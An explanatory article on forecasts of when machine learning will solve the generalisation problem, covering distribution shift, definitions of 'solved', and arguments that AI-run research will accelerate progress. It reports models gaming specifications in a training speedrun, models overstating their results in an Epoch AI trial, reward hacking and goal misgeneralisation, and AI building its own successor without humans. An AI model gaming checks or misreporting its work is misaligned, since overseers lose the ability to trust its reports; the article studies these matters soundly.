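# Forecasts of when machine learning will solve the generalisation problem

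## What generalisation means and what would count as solving it

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Instead of following hand-written rules, a machine-learning system learns from examples. A training program adjusts the system's millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. Developers then rely on the system to handle new cases, which it often does. But its results get worse when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones, and it needs far more examples than a person does to learn a new skill. These two shortfalls make up the generalisation problem.

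Forecasts of when researchers will solve the generalisation problem range from a few years to a decade or more, and some people doubt that it will be solved at a specific date. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they mean different things by "solved". The definition also matters for safety, because an AI agent that stays competent in a new situation may pursue an aim that its designers did not intend (goal misgeneralisation).

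### Training data, test data and the gap

Developers usually measure generalisation by shuffling their examples, training a model on most of them (the training data) and scoring it on the rest (the test data). Because of the shuffling, both sets are samples from the same probability distribution, which determines how likely each kind of case is to appear.

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this assumption a contract that deployment often breaks, for instance when a medical model moves from one hospital to another. In a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the computer scientist Sara Beery said the match between training and test distributions is "never true in the real world". People sometimes create the match by shuffling the data, which *Invariant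 Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes as "not something that Nature does for us". For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, came from different writers working under different conditions, and its compilers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

For a long time this bothered few people, because scores on shuffled test data kept rising. Then many studies found that models with near-human or better scores on shuffled tests failed on other genres of text, on longer sentences or on slightly different wordings of the same task, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language systems. The review also found no agreement on what good generalisation is or how to test for it.

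A little notation makes the problem precise. Call the training distribution P and the distribution that the system meets in use Q. A case is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct answer. For a model f, the loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's output is; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error, which statisticians call the risk, is then

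R(f, P) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases from P,

and R(f, Q) is the same average over cases from Q. A difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The generalisation gap is R(f, Q) − R(f, P), the extra error that comes with the shift, and a model has good out-of-distribution generalisation if its error stays low under Q as well.

(Textbooks often use "generalisation gap" for something else, namely the difference between the error on the training examples themselves and the error over the whole of P. With S for the training examples, the two quantities add up:

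R(f, Q) − R(f, S) = [R(f, P) − R(f, S)] + [R(f, Q) − R(f, P)].

More data from P shrinks the first bracket. It need not shrink the second, which is the one at issue in these forecasts.)

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained an image classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures from those sites and from nine new ones in the same region, with the same species. The classifier got 19% of pictures wrong at the familiar sites and 41% wrong at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so the change of scene probably caused the extra errors.

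### How a rule can score 90% and then 10%

The same 2018 paper opens with photographs of cows on a beach. A commercial image-recognition service failed to detect the cows or labelled them poorly. Arjovsky and colleagues based a thought experiment on cows, and a simplified version shows how a gap arises.

A collection of photographs might be half cows and half camels, with grass in 90% of the cow photographs and sand in 90% of the camel photographs. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" uses only the background, but it is right 90% of the time, so its average error is 0.1. In a second collection, only 10% of the cows stand on grass and only 10% of the camels on sand. The same rule is now right 10% of the time, so its error is 0.9. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors, which is 0.8.

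Suppose another rule uses the animal's shape and gets 85% right in both collections, so its gap is zero. A training procedure that only minimises error on the first collection will still select the background rule, because that rule gets 90% right there. Testing on held-back photographs from the first collection would not reveal the mistake, since 90% of the cows in them also stand on grass.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran their experiment on images of digits. The network had to give one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to 5 to 9. They flipped the label a quarter of the time, so a network using only the digit's shape could be at most 75% accurate. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test.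 A network given the digits in grey scored about 73% in both. The paper's own method, which favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across training sets, scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

So a remedy existed, but it lowered training accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. It required training data in separate batches, with the misleading clue varying from batch to batch, and a problem built to contain exactly one such clue. The mechanism is clear from these small networks of 2018 and 2019, but they are poor evidence about how large current models behave.

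### New inputs, new relations and new combinations

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes, but the distribution of correct answers y for a given x stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The model should still label a pedestrian in a dark image as a pedestrian.

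In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that predict electricity demand from the weather and past use, and fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. The same temperature at the same hour may now go with a different demand. Better perception of the inputs does not help, so the system needs evidence about the new relation and a way to learn from it.

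How a shift is classified can depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, swapping the grass and sand backgrounds is a covariate shift, because a picture of a cow is still a picture of a cow. For a system that uses only the background, the same swap reverses the relation between input and answer.

Generalisation also includes handling new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalisation. A person who knows the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences has no trouble understanding it as the object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) summarises studies in which neural networks often made errors in that situation. Language models still have this difficulty, or at least small or older ones do. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web-page tasks out of ten basic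 modules and raised the number of modules per task from three to eight. Success fell from 85% to 19% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Some of that fall is expected, since a longer task offers more chances to fail. If each module failed independently, the three-module scores would imply success rates of about 65% and 92% at eight modules. The actual scores were far lower, so combining the modules also caused failures. The paper's remedy, a simpler environment learned for the model at test time, raised success to 61% and 88%, close to the rates expected from independent failures.

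*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down if training and test inputs do not overlap. If the training distribution contains no inputs of some type, it gives no relation between those inputs and their answers, so there is nothing to compare a new relation with. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of its training inputs. Whether it does depends on whether the learner's assumptions happen to suit the world. People have such assumptions too, and much of the argument over forecasts is about whether current methods can acquire equally good ones.

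### How current models learn

Large language models learn in several ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up grammar, facts and many skills by doing so. In-context learning happens later and leaves the model itself unchanged. A user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern for as long as they stay there. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete answer, whereas ordinary training scores each fragment separately, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) explores whether that difference helps models handle new combinations of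 familiar elements.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a test or a job, and it can account for much of a system's ability to generalise. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model only on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In their best harness, the model writes code that cuts a long text into pieces and passes each to a fresh language model call. Each call receives a familiar kind of input, even though the task as a whole is new. With this harness, performance on the long tasks tracked performance on the short ones much more closely than it did for the bare model.

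Zhang and colleagues treat the harness and the model as one learning system, which is reasonable if the question is what the product can do. Someone who wants to know what the neural network has learned will need the model's score without the harness. If a forecast of when generalisation will be solved doesn't specify which score counts, it could be judged both true and false at the same time.

Pretraining on a large part of the internet also makes it hard to show that any test case is new, whereas the wildlife camera experimenters knew which sites the classifier had seen. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state where the shift lies, for example between pretraining and the test, or between a later round of training and the test.

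### Chollet's definition of intelligence

High skill at a task shows little about generalisation if the training data covered the task thoroughly. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this the starting point for a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill. In the standard example, chess, a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn the game, because no one is born knowing it. The same cannot be inferred about a program whose developers used their own intelligence to build it to play chess.

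Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure takes into account the scope of the tasks, how hard they are to generalise to, the system's starting knowledge, and the experience it uses. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less experience counts as more intelligent.

The paper also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee; Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. A test of broad or extreme generalisation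 must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know the tasks can build the solutions in.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that this approach can end up too narrow, because a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and little else. The objection is more to the choice of tasks than to the idea of efficiency, since one could measure efficiency just as well on office work or laboratory technique.

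### Three readings of "solved"

**Robustness to distribution shift.** On this reading, the problem is solved when a system works about as well on shifted cases as on familiar ones. A forecaster has to specify in advance how small the measured gap must be and how low the error on familiar cases must be. The second threshold is needed because a system that guesses at random does equally badly on both and so has no gap. A usable forecast might be that by the end of 2030 a single model will identify animals at new camera sites with an error rate at most two percentage points above its rate at familiar sites, and that its rate at familiar sites will be no higher than today's best. Testing the model on pictures taken after its training ended would show whether the forecast was right.

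No finite number of tests could confirm that a model is "robust to every shift". Arjovsky and colleagues define their target as the largest error over all environments that could arise, so a single bad environment would refute the claim, however many good ones had been tested. Beery gives the example of robot vacuum cleaners. The makers collected varied pictures of dog mess so that the machines would stop driving through it, but a customer replied that his still mistook the black stripes on his rug for cliffs. A forecast of this kind of robustness has to specify which shifts it covers and whether the average or the worst result counts.

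**Learning a new task from as little experience as a person needs** is human-level sample efficiency, the meaning closest to Chollet's. To test it, evaluators give the system and a group of people tasks that are new to both and to the system's developers, then count the examples, moves or hours each side uses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) sketched a way to do this for unfamiliar puzzle games, comparing first attempts by how many actions each player takes on a level (action efficiency). A forecast comes true if, on an agreed share of the tasks, the system reaches the skill of a typical first-time player with no more experience than that player needed. It fails if the system still needs several times as much at the deadline.

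Deciding when to start counting a learner's experience is awkward. An adult brings a lifetime of experience to a new game, and a language model brings its pretraining. If the count begins with the first example of the new task, it leaves out the model's pretraining. The conclusion may be quite different if the count includes everything since birth or since the first training step. Either rule is defensible, but the forecaster has to choose one before seeing the result.

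**Continual learning on the job.** On this reading, the problem is solved when a system retains what it learns from experience after deployment without losing what it learned before, as a new employee does over the first year. Neither of the other readings guarantees this. For example, a model could master a new task from three examples in a prompt and lose the skill once the conversation ends.

A fair test would put a system into a real job for about six months and keep an untouched copy from the first day. At the end, both would do new work of the same kind and retake tests of their older abilities. The forecast is right if the experienced system beats the copy by about as much as a person improves in that time and has kept its older abilities. It is wrong if the two perform alike, or if the experienced system improved at the job but forgot older skills. As with the other readings, forecasters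 have to decide whether the harness counts as part of the system. A system that keeps notes in a file and consults them each morning has retained something, even though the model is unchanged. Some forecasters would accept that as continual learning, while others insist on changes to the model itself.

### Why a forecast of AGI is only indirect evidence

Most published forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, rather than any of these three. Under that definition, the date of AGI would be the latest date for a human-level solution to generalisation, because people can learn quickly, learn on the job and cope with a good deal of novelty, and a system with every human cognitive ability could do the same. The solution could come much earlier, for example in a system that learns very well but lacks some other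 human ability.

Many definitions in use are looser and require only human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates these from Chollet's definition and notes that the loosest risk letting existing systems pass trivially. Chollet says developers can raise performance by adding training data. A company could in principle cover nearly every economically useful task this way and meet a performance definition of AGI with a system that still needs thousands of examples to learn a new task.

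The size of the discrepancy is easy to work out. Let A be the event that AGI arrives by some date and G the event that generalisation, on one chosen reading, has been solved by then. Then

P(G) = P(G given A) × P(A) + P(G given not A) × P(not A).

Two forecasters who both put P(A) at 50% can still differ widely on P(G). Suppose the first defines AGI by performance and thinks it could well arrive through coverage alone. This forecaster puts P(G) at 40% if AGI arrives and 10% if it does not, which gives 25% overall. The second defines AGI to include human-like learning, so P(G) is 100% if AGI arrives. With a 30% chance of a solution without AGI, the overall figure is 65%. In a survey about AGI alone, the two would appear to agree.

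## The case that AI-run research will solve it within a few years

The shortest forecasts rest on the idea that AI will soon do most AI research and will find better learning methods faster than people could. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this case in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Soon after that, and by 2030, he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

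This is a large change of view. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if a human-like learner were close, the approach of training on checkable outcomes was "doomed". Companies were still building skills into their models in batches, which seemed an odd use of money if a system that could pick up skills by itself was about to arrive. The newer essay suggests that even if this training never produces a human-like learner directly, it could produce an AI researcher that invents one.

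### The steps of the argument

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel starts from the premise that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their lack of basic learning abilities makes them less useful at work. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but cannot do the job of his video editor. So his argument does not require current models to generalise well.

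The exceptions are tasks whose results a program can check, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works well. Patel thinks much of AI research is like this. For example, a researcher can run a new training recipe and see whether the model reaches the same score with less computing. An AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while staying poor at most other work.

Once that happens, Patel expects as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026).

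The last step extends the argument from AI research to other fields. Patel says that learning methods are usually useful far beyond the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked well for generating text and images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began with school mathematics and simple programming and now help in many fields. If AI researchers find a way for models to learn quickly from few examples, it should also work for tasks such as video editing.

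The argument depends mainly on two of these steps, that narrow AI can do the inventive part of AI research and that the methods it finds are general. The first could be true without the second. AI would then improve very fast at whatever its developers can score, but the generalisation problem would remain.

### Why mathematics changed Patel's mind

Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though possibly ones that nobody had seriously tried. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

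OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents that produced 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on such teams of agents, Patel estimates that one person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to get through that much. Brown says that splitting work among agents is less efficient than giving it all to one, because no agent has the whole picture, but that it avoids waiting years for an answer.

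The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that these systems are automating proof, and that there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this, but he thinks it shows how much the models can do without those abilities, since they still solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also thinks the missing abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and often care about an obscure conjecture mainly because it might lead to a new theory. AI companies want training methods that produce better models, and over the past decade and a half they have found them without much new theory.

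His example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had already seen that attention, which lets a network draw directly on distant parts of a text, could make training easier to parallelise. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the advance required someone to combine existing ideas and keep trying, and current models are very good at both.

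However, results about generalisation are harder to check than mathematical proofs, which weakens the comparison. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. An experiment on a small model also takes little computation, but the result may not hold for a large one, and testing it there can take a large share of a company's computing power. A conjecture also states exactly what has to be proved or disproved, while someone trying to improve generalisation first has to decide what to measure.

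### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu made this objection on X soon after the essay appeared. "Climbing a metric involves defining it," she wrote, arguing that most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy concepts into scores that a system cannot game. A badly chosen score invites reward hacking, in which a model raises the score without doing what it was meant to measure. Wu said Patel had skipped the hard part by assuming that AI would automate the data.

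Patel replies that good measures of general progress already exist, and he gives four examples:

- the prediction error (loss) on text that developers keep out of pretraining,
- how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen,
- how fast a system that has only seen writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity,
- how many open mathematical problems a system can solve.

The first measure is the easiest to use, and developers have relied on it for years. But the text they hold back normally comes from the same distribution as the training text, so a model could improve on it while still depending on clues that fail elsewhere, like the grass behind the cows. Mathematical problems have a different drawback, since the models are already strongest at mathematics.

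The video game measure is much closer to the generalisation problem. Patel calls quick mastery of new games one of the key ways people differ from current AI, and it is a form of sample efficiency. Because the measure depends on speed, a system that eventually wins every game would not necessarily pass. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, during 2027. But Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

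This sort of measure also becomes less informative if companies train on thousands of games, because the next game will resemble something the model has practised. Somebody then has to design games that are different in kind, which is the work Wu had in mind. None of the four would test continual learning.

Patel says that most data improvements come from better filtering and better synthetic (machine-made) text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. He cites his own June 2026 comparison of public datasets and architectures. His claim may describe public pretraining data better than the data companies now buy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which largely agrees with Patel's conclusion, mentions that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. OpenAI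 would have less reason to do this if models generalised well from filtered web text.

### Estimates from Hassabis, Legg and others

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and says he is "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so his estimate implies that machine learning will generalise as well as humans do by about the end of 2029.

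Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is far easier than Patel's version. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had begun to connect gravity with acceleration. In 1700 they had none of that, nor any theory of electromagnetism. Passing either version would be strong evidence of generalisation beyond the training data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on, and the system might have had too little training data. The test also covers only one discovery, and the people running it know the answer, so they would have to avoid steering the system towards it.

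On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's. Whether it requires a solution to generalisation depends on how strictly evaluators apply it. A strict evaluator would require the agent to learn an unfamiliar job in a few months, as an ordinary person can. A looser one might give it a long list of ordinary tasks, which developers could cover with training data.

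Hassabis and Legg estimate when AGI will arrive by any route, so their forecasts support Patel's dates more than his mechanism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addresses the mechanism in *Automating AI Research* (2026), from his newsletter Import AI. He gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, which is the middle step of Patel's argument. Someone who accepted 60% and gave the resulting methods an even chance of solving generalisation by 2030 would put the probability of a solution by this route at 30%.

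In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments slow things down. But he also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He notes that when progress is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal.

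### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Many of these people changed their estimates after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

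METR concluded that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

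The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Patel's argument depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably helped in late 2025. If the pace of research has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 67% faster (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same share, the speedup from AI would be about 23% if the pace has only reached 1.3, and about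 114% if it has reached 3. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff disagreed about AI's contribution and some put it as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

Usage figures are consistent with AI contributing more to research. Patel cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are weaker evidence about results, because a company can spend seven times as much on agents without getting seven times as much research done.

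Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

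For generalisation, the more serious limitation is that METR measured tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Scores on these clear-answer tasks would rise faster if AI were discovering better ways to learn, but also if it were helping the company produce more training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. In the second case, a model's ability to handle something truly new might have improved very little.

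### From twice the pace to six times

Patel's argument depends on the acceleration continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said only, in a stock-market filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed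 that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Tom Davidson, who studies this loop at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, since researchers also need computers to run experiments on. He thinks a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing rules out the strictest version of this concern, but computing could still become the limit later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central findings that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would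 prevent further acceleration. Davidson counts this as some evidence against a limit. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but considers a subsequent intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of computers is fixed. Suppose also that research effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of AI software, and that each doubling of all the effort spent so far yields r doublings of efficiency. Then each doubling of efficiency takes

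2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.6, this is about 0.77, so each doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, it is about 1.19 and progress slows down.

The two values are only illustrations, but the difference between them reflects a real dispute. Some improvements to learning methods become useful only when companies train larger models. Forethought says that if progress in methods were half as fast without growing computing power, r would be half as large as forecasters have assumed, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Progress on generalisation could still continue, but there would be no reason to expect six years of progress in a single year.

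### Attempts to have AI invent a training method

The best evidence on the central step comes from giving models research tasks. One popular contest is to train a small image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. It suits Patel's argument well because anyone can check the result with a stopwatch. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's Claude Fable achieved the best result and introduced new ideas. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly made shallow changes to an existing solution. Most of their gains came from shortening the training from 10.5 passes over the images to between 9 and 9.75. Fable also did the most specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in the rules, so people still had to watch for the problem that Wu described, even though the results were easy to check.

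Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, although the human method was not new to them.

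The first two results count against the claim that models could *already* invent new learning methods. They show less about 2028, because the trial used only one task and its budget was tiny compared with that of the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. The newer models' results are hard to use as evidence either way, because those models knew the method, so the trial partly tested recall and engineering instead of invention. A human discovery can be used in this kind of trial only until it enters the training data, so evaluators need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

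*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) took its questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering on two questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. The study belongs to CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Two questions are too few for a success rate, and researchers may be strict judges of work on their own subject. Still, the results suggest that agents can be capable of the engineering without being able to produce acceptable research.

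These results are compatible with METR's estimate. METR found that AI had not yet made highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". In June, METR (2026) had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That month, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. AI can double the pace of research by doing this incremental work while people still supply the rare new idea.

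The disagreement is then about how rare and how necessary such ideas are. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. As ideas become easier to test, good ones become more valuable. Patel would answer that past breakthroughs, including the transformer, were largely combinations of other people's existing ideas. This seems plausible for improvements within the current approach, but it is less clear for human-like sample efficiency, because nobody knows whether the ideas to combine already exist.

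### Whether the new methods would generalise

If AI-run research does take off, its products still have to work outside the data centre. Forethought's September 2026 analysis covers this step in more depth than Patel's essay. Forethought accepts the sceptics' premise that trained networks generalise badly. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the learning algorithm that produced it can also learn Go, as DeepMind's AlphaZero showed. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people use it for string theory. An AI company would be better placed than evolution, since it could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep what transfers.

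The distinction is sound, and it answers the common objection that a system trained mainly on AI research would be helpless at other jobs, but it does not by itself provide sample efficiency. AlphaZero played tens of millions of practice games to master chess and had to start again for Go. It also had a perfect simulator and a clear result for each game, which few jobs offer. The transformer and AlphaZero are famous partly because they worked on many problems. Methods that worked on only one get less attention, so a list of successes makes transfer look more reliable than it is.

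Forethought expects AI to reach human sample efficiency by the end of an intelligence explosion, and describes several ways this could happen. Researchers could find better algorithms for training from scratch. They could extend in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does, or have a model turn a little real experience into a lot of synthetic practice. If all of that failed, AI companies could search for an entirely new approach, since humans show that efficient learning is possible. But Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will reach the human level. It also concedes that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, so there is no established trend to extrapolate for the quantity that matters most to this forecast.

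What Forethought calls a "paradigm tax" would slow AI-run research. Current models understand the transformer so well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and because models have weak sample efficiency, a few papers about the new technique will not be enough. An AI might therefore match human researchers on inherited methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. Companies could have AI write the missing material, at considerable expense.

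The second obstacle is data quality. Until now, developers have improved it by filtering out poor text and collecting the work of experts. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this would be slower than copying experts but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

Forethought argues that neither source of delay would stop the acceleration. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the delays together more than doubled the length of the explosion. The reasoning depends on the percentage slowdown staying about the same. In this example, if the multiplier of 1.5 grew by a third with each step, every step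 would take 18 months. Forethought's reason for expecting a constant slowdown is that every new paradigm arrives without a library, but it has no measurements of the slowdown.

AI would learn actual jobs last. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Many firms would refuse to share such data because it often gives them an advantage. Even so, Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that held out would struggle to compete.

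Forethought is less confident about the phase before this. Reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to build separate training data for most parts of AI research, including parts like research taste that have left few records, and Forethought says this might significantly delay automation. The generalisation problem could therefore delay the research that is supposed to solve it. Patel would reply that AI research has enough checkable parts to get started. The acceleration at Anthropic supports him on engineering, but the Epoch AI and Kirgis results suggest that the remaining parts matter too.

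Researchers who build models see the same danger, though they disagree about its likelihood. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded two months before his essay, Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not exist in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which the "true spark of generalization" never comes. AI would be extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap between those environments and the real world would keep it from doing other things as well. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

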